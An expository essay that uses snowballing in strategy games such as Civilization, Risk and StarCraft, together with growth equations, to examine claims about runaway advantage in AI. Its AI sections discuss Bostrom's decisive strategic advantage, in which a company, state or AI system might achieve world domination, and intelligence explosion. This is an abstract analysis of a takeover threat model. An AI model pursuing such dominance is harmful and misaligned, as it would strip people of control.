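# Snowballing in strategy games as a model of runaway advantage in AI

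## Growing leads in strategy games and in AI

Snowballing happens when a small lead grows into a large one because each gain makes the next easier. The word is common among players and designers of strategy games, where a few extra cities in the first hour can decide a contest with many hours left to run. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe a similar process, in which a company, a state or an AI system gets slightly ahead in AI and uses that AI to get further ahead, until nobody can catch up. How useful the games are as a guide to AI depends on how leads grow in each. Games are the easier starting point because their rules are public and people play them repeatedly.

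### Two extra cities

Firaxis's Civilization VI (2016) is a 4X game, a genre named for exploring, expanding, exploiting and exterminating. The game journalist Alan Emrich coined the term in 1993 in a review of the space-empire game Master of Orion. In Civilization, each player leads a people from antiquity to the space age over several hundred turns.

Suppose two neighbours each have one city of four citizens. One, the expander, trains two settlers (units that found new cities) and sends them to empty land nearby. The other builds up its existing city.

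At first, expanding gives the player no advantage. The publisher, 2K, explains in the game's manual that each settler takes one citizen from its home city, and that a city can build only one thing at a time, so a city building settlers cannot also build soldiers. The expander now has two citizens in the old city and one in each of the two new ones, for the same total of four as the neighbour, but has more land to defend.

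The return on expansion comes through food. Each citizen can work one tile of land and eats two units of food a turn, and the surplus accumulates until there is enough to add another citizen. Larger cities need more food for each new citizen. Civilization Wiki, a player-maintained reference site, lists 15 units for a city's second citizen, 44 for its fifth and 126 for its twelfth. The neighbour with one city therefore needs 672 units of surplus food to grow from four citizens to twelve, while the expander can reach twelve with 201 units by growing each of three cities to four citizens. With 201 units, the neighbour would reach only seven. In the CivFanatics forum thread *Settlers vs food*, a player who made a similar calculation valued one settler at 70 units of food if it leaves a city of four, and at 290 if it leaves a city of eight.

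Since an update that Civilization Wiki dates to February 2018, each citizen has also produced half a unit of science per turn. The expander's twelve citizens yield 6 units and the neighbour's yield 3.5, and each player's palace adds 2. If every city then gets a library, worth 2 more, the expander has 14 units of science a turn and the neighbour 7.5. Science buys technologies, which unlock stronger units and better buildings. Three cities can also train a soldier, a builder and another settler at the same time. In another forum thread, *Infinite city spam*, a player complained that "everything scales better with more cities". Conquest extends the cycle, since a captured city keeps roughly three quarters of its citizens and produces for its new owner. The process mainly needs land. According to Civilization Wiki, settlers in an earlier game in the series can expand a civilization exponentially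 if there is land for it.

The leading player is still far from formally winning. To win by science, for instance, a player must research much of a tree of more than 65 technologies and then build the rockets for a colony on Mars. Well before that, the neighbour is behind in citizens, research and soldiers, and both players know who will win. Soren Johnson, the designer of the 4X game Old World, complains in *Old World Designer Notes #11* about games that make the winner "push End Turn fifty more times" after the outcome is no longer in doubt.

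Stewart (2017), in *Five Suggestions for 4X Fun*, estimates that a typical 4X game is effectively over two thirds or three quarters of the way through. The estimate is based on experience rather than match records. Stewart also makes a bolder claim than Johnson, who describes the wait between when players can see the result and when the game ends. Stewart thinks a good strategy has won or lost long before the players find out.

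Firaxis treats snowballing as a defect. In *Civilization VII Dev Diary #1*, its creative director, Ed Beach, describes it as something small that gathers momentum and becomes unstoppable. He reports that competitive players rarely choose civilizations whose strengths come late, because by then someone has "an insurmountable lead". He adds that more than half of Civilization VI players never finished a campaign, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because people abandon games that they are winning, losing or just tired of. Beach also blames tedious management in the diary, and when Kerr interviewed him for *Firaxis' big swing with Civilization VII* (2024), he mostly blamed pacing, with sessions lasting 15 to 20 hours and players facing more and more chores per turn.

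### Positive and negative feedback

Designers explain the pattern with the feedback loop, an idea from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In a feedback loop, the result of a process acts back on the process. Negative feedback shrinks differences. The usual example is a thermostat, which switches the cooling on when a room gets too warm and off when it is cool enough. Positive feedback enlarges differences, as a faulty thermostat would if it switched the cooling on whenever the room was already cold. "Positive" does not mean good here, and positive feedback can drive decline as well as growth. For example, a player who loses a city has fewer citizens to defend the next one.

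In a 1999 talk at the Game Developers Conference, the game designer Marc LeBlanc described two versions of basketball he had invented, each with one new rule. In Positive Feedback Basketball, the winning team may have an extra player on the court for every N points of difference in the score. In Negative Feedback Basketball, the extra player goes to the losing team. Salen and Zimmerman recount the example in *Games as Cybernetic Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on game design.

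If N is 5, a team that goes five points ahead in the positive version plays six against five. That makes it more likely to go ten ahead and play seven against five, and it keeps gaining players as its lead grows. Between two equally good teams, luck may decide who first leads by five, and the rule then turns that lead into a rout. In the negative version, the team that falls five behind gets a sixth player, and it gets a seventh if it falls ten behind. Once it closes the gap to less than five, it loses the extra players. Both teams go on scoring, but the difference between their scores stays near zero. Salen and Zimmerman note that the rule could just as well remove players, either from the leading team to keep the game close or from the trailing team to widen the gap.

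LeBlanc drew general rules from examples like these. Positive feedback destabilizes a game, can end it, and magnifies early successes, while negative feedback stabilizes a game, can prolong it, and magnifies late successes. Ordinary basketball has a little negative feedback, because the team that has just conceded a basket gets the ball. This example comes from *Feedback Loops and Balance*, a set of SUNY Oswego lecture slides that also uses 4X games to illustrate positive feedback.

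LeBlanc's rule depends on the gap between the teams, whereas in the Civilization example of the two neighbours, each player's food feeds that player's own growth, whoever is in front. Salen and Zimmerman describe the real-time strategy game Warcraft II in similar terms. Players spend resources on units that gather more resources, and all the players build such loops in parallel. A slight advantage, such as capturing a rich gold mine, can be enough to overwhelm an opponent. But the opponent is growing too, so we can't tell from the loop alone whether the gap will widen.

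When a lead widens far enough, the game has a runaway leader, a player so far ahead that the others have almost no chance, though the game is not over. Talton, in *Play ends when the outcome is apparent*, describes the moment when one player's "engine", the combination of assets that produces points or resources, pulls ahead and the rest cannot hope to catch up. Talton advises designers to put the finish line as close to that moment as possible. Other designers add rules that help whoever is behind, with mixed success. William Dyce, lead designer of the 4X game Humankind, told PCGamesN that the "economic snowball" problem was "pretty endemic" to turn-based strategy.

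### Decisive strategic advantage and intelligence explosion

In the debate about AI, the counterpart of the runaway leader is an actor with a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A company with most of the market for AI would not meet this definition, and neither would a state with the strongest army if other states could still deter it. Whether an actor meets it also depends on the strength of the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not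 be enough today. The definition concerns what an actor could do. Bostrom treats it as a further question whether the actor would use the advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. If an AI system became good enough at AI research to design a better system, that system would also be a better researcher and would produce its own successor sooner, and so on. Bostrom connects this with decisive advantage because fast progress makes a short head start worth more. If two projects are three months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead. If capability comes to double every month, the same gap makes the leader eight times as capable.

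Positive feedback does not have to produce explosive growth. Grace pointed out to the reading group that people can invest money to get more money, yet financial returns grow at a fairly steady rate, and asked why intelligence should be different. One reader answered that a mind's investment in its own design would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth, which looks steady from inside, would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This answer is a conjecture, but it shows where the disagreement lies. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has to believe that the feedback will get stronger over time, whereas snowballing in a game only requires the feedback to continue.

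### Five claims

The comparison between a snowballing game and a lead in AI contains at least five claims.

1. Gains make further gains easier. In Civilization, citizens gather the food that supports more citizens. In AI, better models might help researchers to build better models, or revenue from one model might pay for the computers that train the next.
2. The lead widens relative to rivals. The leader has to outgrow the others, who may have loops of their own.
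3. The leader can turn a lead in resources into control. In a 4X game this means cities, territory or a victory condition. In AI, at the limit, it means Bostrom's world domination.
4. Rivals cannot stop it, whether by catching up, by joining forces or by attacking first.
5. The outcome is settled before it is visible. By the time the rivals understand what is happening, nothing they do will change the result.

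Each of these can hold or fail separately. If two Warcraft players' economies both double every five minutes, gains bring further gains for both, but the richer player's share of the total does not change. A lead can also widen without feedback, as when a slightly faster runner gains a few metres on every lap. Whether a lead is growing can also depend on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. With twelve citizens against seven, the player who expanded in the earlier example has an absolute lead of five and a relative lead of about 1.7 to 1. If both populations double, the absolute lead grows to ten and the relative lead does not change.

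Wealth does not guarantee control. Salen and Zimmerman observe that in Warcraft II, skilful battle tactics can defeat an opponent with more resources. In AI, it may also be unclear who the leader is. Grace imagines a program so capable that all its copies together outperform the rest of humanity, and points out that this need not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

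The same lead under the same rules can be safe against some opponents and precarious against others. Johnson writes that in a free-for-all among human players, nobody is surprised when the losing players, including former allies, gang up on the leader. Most people hate it when computer opponents do the same, so Johnson's do not gang up by default. Rivals in AI can also acquire the leader's technology by copying, trade, hiring or theft. This spread is called diffusion, and it bears on both the second and fourth claims.

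Visibility matters mostly because rivals who cannot see a lead have no reason to unite against it. In a 4X game, much of the map is hidden, so a distant empire can grow for a long time before anyone meets it. But a lead can be unstoppable even when everyone can see it, as in Positive Feedback Basketball, where the score and the number of players are in plain view.

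## How game rules make a lead grow or shrink

In Positive Feedback Basketball, somebody has to watch the scoreboard and send on the extra players. Salen and Zimmerman's *Games as Cybernetic Systems* describes LeBlanc's model of feedback, which splits that job into parts like those of a thermostat. The game state is everything the rules keep track of at a given moment. In chess, this means the position of the pieces, the captured pieces and whose turn it is. It does not include the players' skill or mood, although these affect what happens next. A scoring function measures some aspect of the state, as a thermometer measures temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a set value. Depending on the result, a mechanical bias tilts the game towards one side, as an air conditioner cools a room. In cybernetics, these three parts are called the sensor, the comparator and the activator.

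In LeBlanc's version of basketball, the scoring function is the difference between the two teams' scores, the controller counts how many times N goes into that difference, and the bias is the extra players.

Under LeBlanc's rules, favouring the leading team makes early baskets matter more and shortens the game, while favouring the trailing team prolongs it. Enough negative feedback can prevent a game from ever ending, as in Salen and Zimmerman's imagined version of the children's race game Chutes and Ladders, where everybody goes back to the start whenever anybody gets ahead.

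LeBlanc also warned designers that feedback can arise by accident. In ordinary Chutes and Ladders, a player has to land exactly on the last square. A player three squares away cannot use a four, five or six, so wastes half of all rolls while the others catch up. The rule shrinks the lead even though nothing in the game measures it, and Salen and Zimmerman concede that a strict systems theorist would not call this feedback. Most loops in strategy games look similarly unplanned, and a designer may not notice how strong they are until players exploit them.

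### When the score is part of the play

In *Slippery Slope and Perpetual Comeback*, the game designer David Sirlin tests whether a game will snowball by asking whether the score is separate from the means of play. In basketball it is, so a team that is 20 points ahead has the same chance of scoring next as it would if it were 20 points behind. In chess, a player who loses a piece is closer to defeat and also has less to attack and defend with. Sirlin calls this double penalty a "slippery slope" because people easily confuse the terms "positive feedback" and "negative feedback".

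His best example comes from StarCraft, a real-time strategy game in which workers gather minerals that players spend on soldiers and more workers. If one player attacks early and the other repels the attack, both might lose soldiers of about the same value, but the defender also loses one worker. That would put the defender one point behind in a game with a separate score, but in StarCraft the lost worker would have helped to produce more workers. The attacker's income therefore rises faster from then on, and the defender can lose the game because of a slightly clumsy defence in the first minutes.

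Fighting games show that the double penalty is a design choice. Street Fighter and Marvel vs. Capcom 2 both end when one side runs out of health, but only the second has the penalty. In Street Fighter, a character who is one hit from defeat still has every move. In Marvel vs. Capcom 2, each player has a team of three, and the two characters waiting off-screen can jump in to help. A player with one character left fights without help against an opponent who still has it, and Sirlin reports that comebacks are rare.

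Sirlin prefers a "limited slippery slope", in which the disadvantage has a ceiling and wears off. He would not remove the effect entirely, because he argues that a game with no carry-over can feel like a string of unrelated decisions. A character who gets knocked down in Street Fighter briefly has fewer options, but cannot be knocked down again while already down, and then stands up with all its moves. He suggests that a strategy game could similarly refund the cost of destroyed units after a delay, so that the loser of a battle would be weaker for a few minutes and then recover. Chess and StarCraft lack both the ceiling and the recovery, as do most 4X games, where a lost city goes on producing for the enemy.

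### Stalemates and routs

Removing too much positive feedback from a game creates a different problem. Adams (2002), in *Designer's Notebook*, uses what he calls balance graphs to show how much positive feedback a game needs. The horizontal axis shows time, and the vertical axis shows player A's lead over player B. The line starts at zero, and is above zero when A is ahead and below zero when B is ahead. Dotted lines at the top and bottom mark the lead at which A or B wins.

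In a sprint, the line climbs steadily if A is the faster runner. Adams mentions evidence that runners try harder when someone is just in front of them, which is why Roger Bannister trained with pacesetters. That would be negative feedback, but it is not in the rules of the race. In the children's card game War, which is all luck, the line wanders around zero and may not reach either dotted line for hours. War has some positive feedback, because a player who captures an ace keeps it (Adams says it has none), but the effect is evidently too weak to end the game quickly. A little more would help, since a player who got far enough ahead by luck would then go on to win.

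If positive feedback starts too soon, the lead wavers once or twice and then grows rapidly. The game is fair, because either player could have got the first real lead, but it is over almost at once. Strong negative feedback makes the lead swing wildly, because each player's lead brings about its own reversal. Adams wants the lead to stay near zero for a while and then grow gradually, preferably for the better player. He also wants the game to end quickly once the lead is commanding, and criticizes Monopoly because the losers may have to sit through another half hour or more after everyone knows who will win.

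Adams suggests several ways to restrain positive feedback, which act on different parts of the process. American professional football uses two of them. Winning teams earn more money, which they could use to hire the best young players and keep winning. The league therefore lets the worst teams choose first among the new players, which is negative feedback. It also limits teams to 53 players during the season and caps each team's total salaries. The salary cap applies to every team, whatever its rank, so money beyond a certain amount buys no further advantage.

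A designer can also keep the loop but change what counts as winning. A chess player with fewer pieces can still win by checkmate, and a mission in a strategy game can depend on stealth or on surviving for a certain time. Role-playing games let the hero grow stronger without limit but supply stronger monsters. Adams's last suggestion is to increase the influence of chance, though he does not much like it because bad luck can hit the player who is behind as easily as the leader.

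One of his own unpublished games, Genesis: The Hand of God, had a positive feedback loop that needed no restraint. Worshippers in wet country gave their god water power, which the god could use to make more rain. The team saw the loop immediately but decided it did not matter, because too much rain drowned the worshippers and having a lot of water gave no direct advantage over an opponent. So a resource can produce more of itself without giving any player a competitive lead.

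### The cost and return of a loop

LeBlanc and Adams classify feedback as positive or negative and, loosely, as strong or weak. Dormans wanted to describe it in more detail in his doctoral thesis on game design, *Engineering Emergence* (2012). His Machinations software lets a designer draw a game's economy as a diagram and then run it. Resources such as money or armies flow between nodes, and the amount at one node can change the rate of flow elsewhere. If a chain of these connections leads back to where it began, the game has a feedback loop.

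Dormans describes a feedback loop by what a player has to invest in it, how much it returns, how fast the return comes and how long it lasts. He also notes whether the loop is positive or negative, whether it builds things up or destroys them, and how many parts of the game it passes through. Negative feedback can apply to building, as in the board game Power Grid, where the leaders pay more to extend and fuel their networks of power plants. A loop's effect depends on how these properties combine. A small return can have a large effect if it is permanent, and negative feedback can make a game less stable if it is powerful but arrives late.

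His main example is Risk, a board game in which armies fight over a map of the world. In the rules he describes, a player chooses each turn to build armies or attack. A successful attack starts three positive feedback loops.

In the basic loop, players use armies to win territories, which then bring them more armies. A player with twelve territories gets four armies when building, one for every three territories. If an attack wins three more territories, each build brings five. But if the player loses four armies in that attack, it takes four builds for the one extra army per build to make up the loss. Dormans observes that attackers often lose more armies than a single build returns. Players therefore like to build for several turns in a row, and the game needs a special rule to limit them to three.

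Cards create another positive loop. A player who attacks successfully gets one card that turn, no matter how many battles they win, and can exchange certain sets of three cards for armies. The number of armies depends on the set, and so partly on luck. The last positive loop comes from continents, which are fixed groups of territories. A player who holds a whole continent gets bonus armies every turn, including turns spent attacking.

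| Loop in Risk | Cost | Return | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territories | Armies lost in attacks | One army per three territories, when building | Fairly slow | As long as the player holds the territories |
| Cards | A successful attack for each card | Uncertain, sometimes large | Slow, at one card a turn | One payment for each set |
| Continents | High, as the player needs the whole group | High | Fast, with armies every turn | Until a rival takes one of the territories |

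The continent loop's weakness is that it looks like the obvious way to win. Everyone can see who has a continent and what it is worth, so the other players attack that player harder. Dormans draws these attacks as a fourth, negative loop. He considers the result rather crude, because either a player keeps a continent and has a very good chance of winning, or the others break it and the player loses a large investment. He suggests smaller bonuses and more regions, which would provoke less opposition and give players bonuses more often.

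LeBlanc thought that most games in which players can attack each other have some negative feedback, because rational players will attack the leader. Dormans agrees that players often do this, but points out that they can also gain by attacking a weak player, who is an easy source of territories and cards, and that widens the gap. This matters for the claim that rivals cannot stop a leader, because under the same rules players may unite against the leader in one game and compete for the loser's territory in the next.

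Dormans tested some loops by simulation, using smaller games than Risk. In one, two computer-controlled players race to collect 30 units of distance. Each starts by producing one unit of energy every ten seconds. Three units buy an upgrade, which adds another unit every ten seconds. The patient player buys four upgrades before starting to run, while the hasty player buys only two. When energy arrives at a steady rate, the patient player always wins. Dormans then made production random, with each upgrade adding ten percentage points to the chance of getting a unit in any second. The average rates were the same, but the hasty player now won 232 of 1,000 races. Chance did much of what Adams said it could do, without any rule to help the player who was behind.

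Dormans also simulated SimWar, a minimal war game that the designer Will Wright described in a talk in 2003. Players can build factories, which produce resources, or spend resources on defensive and offensive units. One script built a single factory and then put everything into an early attack. The other favoured factories and defence. The early attacker won two of 1,000 games. Dormans tried to help it by making defensive units more expensive, but this had little effect, even when they cost more than offensive ones. The price of factories relative to offensive units mattered much more. The simulation tested the loops only under fixed plans. Human players would have adapted and might have found a better moment to attack.

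### Land, science and conquest

A 4X game contains several loops of this kind at once. In the most familiar one, land increases production, production builds settlers, and settlers claim more land, as in the example of the two neighbours. The best strategy in the first Civilization was to cover every fourth tile with a city, which players call Infinite City Sleaze or Infinite City Sprawl. Soren Johnson, who worked on Civilization III and IV before Old World, lists the remedies in *Old World Designer Notes #2*. Corruption and waste made extra cities less valuable in Civilization III. Each new city added maintenance costs in Civilization IV and increased unhappiness across the empire in Civilization V.

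Johnson does not think that any of these measures worked, or that players enjoyed them. The measures slow the player down, but "more cities are still always better". In Dormans's terms, they raise the cost of a city or lower its return, and the loop keeps running as long as a new city eventually pays for itself. A designer could raise the cost until new cities no longer paid for themselves, but Johnson says the game would then punish players for building an empire, which is what they bought it to do.

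He prefers games with a fixed number of places to settle. In Master of Orion, players can settle only the planets on the map. Endless Legend divides the land into territories with room for one city each, and Old World marks the possible city sites at the start. These limits stop players from adding extra cities between existing ones, but one player can still take most of the sites. If anything, each site becomes more valuable, because taking it also denies it to other players. Old World slows expansion by putting tribes on most of the sites, so an expanding player needs soldiers as well as settlers.

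Players can also use land to grow without adding cities. Workers build farms and mines, whose output supports further growth. In *Old World Designer Notes #6*, Johnson says that he had to keep players from building these improvements so quickly that the economy became exponential. He did this mainly by limiting the supply of orders. In Civilization, every unit can move every turn, so a player with 50 workers can use all of them. In Old World, each action uses an order from a common pool, and a worker needs several turns of orders to finish a mine. A player at war may not have enough orders left to keep the workers busy. The supply of orders grows as a ruler's achievements accumulate, but more slowly than the number of units.

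Science also compounds, because some technologies unlock buildings that produce more science. Games usually slow this growth by making later technologies require more science. If a player's science output doubles but the next technology requires twice as much science, the player gains technologies no faster than before. A rival who is further back still needs less science for each technology, which helps limit the gap between them.

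Technologies can also spread from the leader to everyone else. For Civilization III, Johnson added a bargaining table at which players could trade almost anything. As he recalls in Designer Notes' *My Elephant in the Room, Part 3*, people soon complained that the computer opponents all had the same technologies, because each opponent was selling every new discovery to all the others. Selling made sense because the seller kept the technology and got something for it. The only drawback was that a rival got it too, but if one player refused to sell ironworking to the Babylonians, somebody else would. To human players, the computer opponents looked like a cartel. In Civilization IV, Johnson made the computer players unwilling to trade technologies with anyone they disliked or with whoever was in the lead. That turned trade into negative feedback, since the leader had to discover everything alone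 while the others could still exchange discoveries.

The conquest loop is potentially the strongest. Adams notes that in any war game, destroying one enemy unit makes it easier to destroy the next. The effect is much stronger if the winner can use what the loser had. In chess, a captured piece leaves the board, but in shogi, the Japanese form of chess, the captor can return it to the board as their own. Most real-time strategy games do not let players use captured factories, because a player who could immediately build soldiers in them would win too soon. 4X games do let players use captured cities, which can produce new armies close to the next target.

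Strategy games usually slow conquest through upkeep and unrest. Units use up money or food for as long as they exist, so a large army drains resources whenever it isn't capturing anything. Old World also has Discontent, a measure of anger that builds up in each city. Johnson admits that nobody has ever called it the best part of the game, but he says in *Old World Designer Notes #5* that it is there because something has to counteract positive feedback loops and keep them "from snowballing too much".

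The last check on a leader is a coalition of the other players. Old World's computer opponents form one only if the player turns on a setting called Ruthless, which Johnson added for the minority who like it. Rivals unite against an empire because it is bigger than theirs, whereas upkeep depends only on the empire's own size, so an empire of twenty cities pays the same whether its rivals have five cities or thirty. A coalition can stop a leader whom upkeep would only slow down, but only if the rivals notice in time and trust each other enough to act.

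These loops also feed one another. More land supports more citizens, who produce more science, which improves the army, which takes more land. Civilization offers separate victories for conquest, culture and science, but a player writing on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, found that a different player is rarely ahead in each. An opponent weak enough to conquer easily is usually too weak to attract the tourists that a cultural victory requires. Separate victory conditions therefore give less protection against a runaway leader than Adams's advice about redefining victory suggests. They help when each requires a different kind of strength, but in Civilization most kinds of strength come from having more cities.

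### Winning before anyone notices

Stewart uses a distinction from military science between strategy, operations and tactics to explain why the outcome of a 4X game is often settled long before the end. A strategy is a plan for a large area and a long time. Other people or units carry it out through many smaller operations, each made up of still smaller engagements. Nobody can tell whether the plan was good until the results add up. By then, the player with the better plan may have an advantage too large for clever tactics to overturn.

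Dormans's race between the patient and the hasty player illustrates this. He does not give the timings, but they follow from the production rates if each unit of distance takes one unit of energy. The hasty player has two upgrades after 45 seconds and starts running. The patient player starts after about 63 seconds, when the hasty one is five units ahead, and catches up at around 89 seconds. The patient player finishes at 123 seconds, while the hasty player would need 145. For the first minute and a half, distance covered is therefore a misleading guide to who will win.

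The hasty player could change course by stopping to buy more upgrades, but only within about 57 seconds of the start. After that, as long as the patient player follows the script, the hasty player cannot win even with the best choice of upgrades, even though the hasty player is in front at that point and the patient player has not moved.

So the fifth claim, that the outcome is settled before it is visible, can be true in a game. It is true in this race partly because spectators watch distance instead of energy production. Somebody who watched production would have seen the patient player pull ahead after 55 seconds, just in time to warn the hasty one. The claim also depends on neither luck nor other players changing the outcome. With random production, the hasty player won almost a quarter of the races, and in Risk the other players could have attacked the patient one before the investment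 paid off. Stewart's argument works best for a game in which rivals cannot see each other's plans and have few ways to disrupt them.

Players do not much enjoy the wait that follows. Designers could shorten it by weakening the positive feedback loops, but they have good reasons not to weaken them very far. Games without positive feedback can drag on, as the card game War does. Players also want their early decisions to matter later, and building something that grows is most of the appeal of an empire game. According to slides from SUNY Oswego, positive feedback frustrates players who feel they have no chance, but negative feedback can feel like a punishment for winning. Sirlin mentions that the racing game Mario Kart gives the best items to whoever is furthest behind, so some players deliberately stay out of first place for most of the race.

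### Tuned for enjoyment

Designers chose the strength of every loop in this catalogue, and they explain openly how they did it. In Old World, Johnson first followed Civilization and made a mine or farm yield very little until the player assigned a specialist to it. Players then had so little early on that he had to lower prices, and later they had more than they could spend. He raised the basic output and cut the specialist's bonus to 50 or 100 percent. He wanted numbers that made the game playable from beginning to end, and his account doesn't suggest that he based them on historical data.

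Designers decide which rules will slow a leader based on what makes a good game. Real-time strategy games do not let players use captured factories because the games would be too short, though real armies have no such rule. Old World turns coalitions off by default to please players. Some rules that slow a leader are a response to players who will put up with any tedium that helps them win. Johnson writes in Designer Notes' *GD Column 17* that "players will optimize the fun out of a game" if they get the chance. Infinite City Sleaze was an example, and later games used corruption, maintenance and unhappiness to try to stop it.

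Johnson thinks that 4X empires are too secure. After a nation's early expansion, little goes wrong inside it, and it gains new powers without losing old ones. Designers call this Eternal China Syndrome, a name he admits is unfair to Chinese history. He considers such stability unhistorical but objects to it mainly because it is dull, so in Old World he gave nations rulers who grow old and die, taking their special powers with them.

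A small change to a game's numbers can reverse the lesson we might draw from it. If the finish line in Dormans's race were at 10 units instead of 30, the hasty player would win by about four seconds, and the race would look like proof that investment is a waste of time. In SimWar, a high enough price for factories favours the early attacker. Dormans adds that most published real-time strategy games favour early attacks because those are harder to carry out and players master them later. Games can show that a kind of feedback loop is possible and what might slow it. But the speed at which three cities overwhelm one in Civilization depends on the price Firaxis set for a settler, so it is not evidence of how quickly any lead would grow outside the game.

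## When a lead widens: the mathematics

Two empires can both have strong positive feedback without either pulling away from the other. What matters is how growth depends on size. One equation covers the main possibilities:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is a side's size, perhaps in citizens, and dx/dt is the amount it adds per unit of time. The constant k is the same for both sides, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on size. If p is 0, both sides add the same amount whatever their size. If p is above 0, the bigger side adds more, which is positive feedback.

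For the relative lead to grow, the bigger side also needs the higher percentage growth rate. If a side of size x grows by k·x^p per unit of time, its growth divided by its size is k·x^(p−1), which rises with size only if p is above 1. If p is exactly 1, the ratio between the two sides stays the same. If p is between 0 and 1, the ratio shrinks, even though each side grows faster as it gets bigger.

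Biologists have used the same equation to model molecules that copy themselves. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* credits it to Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, who were modelling the evolution that came before living cells.

### Three exponents

Suppose two sides start with 110 and 100. If p is 0.5 and k is 1, each side grows per unit of time by the square root of its size. At first the larger side grows by about 10.5, or 9.5 percent, and the smaller by 10, or 10 percent. By time 20, the gap has doubled but the ratio has fallen from 1.10 to about 1.05. Among self-copying molecules, growth of this kind lets weaker competitors survive, and *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes the result as "coexistence of everyone".

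If p is 1, growth is proportional to size, like money at a fixed rate of interest. At 5 percent per turn, the gap grows from 10 to about 115 in 50 turns, while the ratio stays at 1.10.

If p is 2, the percentage growth rate itself doubles whenever the size doubles. Mathematicians call this form of superexponential growth hyperbolic, and its formula is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is the starting size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this formula to the output of countries. To keep the numbers simple, count in hundreds, so that the sides start at 1.1 and 1, and let k be 0.01. They begin by growing at 1.1 and 1 percent per unit of time, which looks harmless. At time 50 the ratio is still only 1.22. It reaches about 1.8 at time 80 and 11 at time 90.

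| Exponent | Time | Larger side | Smaller side | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 420 | 400 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,261 | 1,147 | 115 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 80 | 917 | 500 | 417 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 90 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 |

Whatever the exponent, the smaller side follows the same path as the larger one, a fixed time behind. With p at 2, the smaller side takes about nine units of time to reach the leader's starting size, and it stays nine units behind for as long as the formula holds. The ratio of their sizes depends on how much the leader grows during that delay, which is 10 percent early on and a factor of ten or more near the end. For the same reason, a three-month head start in AI matters more when progress is faster.

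The two sides may also differ in k, because one has better land or plays better. Suppose the leader starts 10 percent ahead and grows exponentially at 6 percent per turn, while the follower grows at 5. The ratio between them then rises by about 1 percent per turn, reaching 1.77 after 50 turns and 10 after 233. If the rates are swapped, the follower overtakes in the eleventh turn. A lasting difference in exponential growth rates eventually outweighs any head start, and it can widen a lead even when being bigger gives no extra advantage.

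### Growth towards infinity

In the hyperbolic formula, the denominator shrinks steadily to zero, at which point the size becomes infinite. This happens at time 100 for the smaller side and at about time 91 for the larger. The smaller side takes 50 units of time to double, 25 to double again, then 12.5, and so on. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 100 units of time.

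No real process can do this. It would need unlimited material and would have to double faster than anything can be built or raised. Something must slow it down before then, but the formula doesn't show what or when.

Human population growth once looked like an example. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population estimates covering nearly 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. In 1960, the population was doubling about every 30 years. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve implied that the doubling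 time would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025.

In fact the population has grown from about 3 billion to just over 8 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecasts were fairly accurate until about 1993. Cohen said they failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Yakovenko (2025) revisited the question with data up to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. If growth is hyperbolic, one divided by the population falls in a straight line towards zero, which makes the pattern easy to check. Yakovenko found such a line from about 1700 to 2000, heading for zero in 2030. Growth was much slower before 1700, and since 2000 the data have curved away from the line. The three centuries of good fit could not be used to predict when the pattern would end.

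This matters for a race because nearly all of the widening comes late. In the example with 110 and 100, the leader has to grow tenfold to be twice as big as the follower, and a hundredfold to be 11 times as big. If something stops the leader at ten times its starting size, the ratio never gets above 2. If each side has its own limit of the same size, the follower reaches it nine units of time after the leader and the lead disappears. If both are filling the same land, the leader may have taken most of it before the follower can catch up.

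### How luck picks a winner

These equations leave out chance. The simplest model that includes it is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour, so this is the p = 1 case with randomness added.

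The share of white balls eventually settles, but it can do so at any value. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher point out in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* that every possible final count is equally likely, so white is as likely to finish with less than 10 percent of the balls as with 45 to 55 percent. Someone who first saw the urn when it was 90 percent white might look for a reason why white was better, when white had only come up in the first few draws.

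Drinea and colleagues study a more general version, in which balls arrive one at a time and land in one of two bins. The chance that a bin gets the next ball is proportional to the number of balls it already holds, raised to the power p. They had competition between companies in mind. If two messaging services do not work well together, for example, new users have a reason to join the one with more users. When p is below 1, the shares drift towards half each, even if they start far apart. They call this negative feedback, although the fuller bin is still more likely to get each new ball. When p is above 1, one bin ends up with almost all the balls.

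The early period in which luck decides the leader can be very short. If p is 2 and each bin starts with one ball, the bins are equally likely to get the first new ball. The bin that gets it then has two balls against one, which makes it four times as likely as the other to get the next ball. If it gets that one too, it is nine times as likely to get the one after. A formula in the paper implies that about 54 percent of the time, the bin that gets the first new ball also gets every later one. By the time there are 1,000 balls, there is an 86 percent chance that one bin holds five or fewer.

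Luck matters less when both sides are already large. Drinea and colleagues also start a contest at 200 balls against 100, again with p at 2. By the time there are a million balls, the smaller bin typically has about 200, so it has received only about 100 of the 999,700 new ones.

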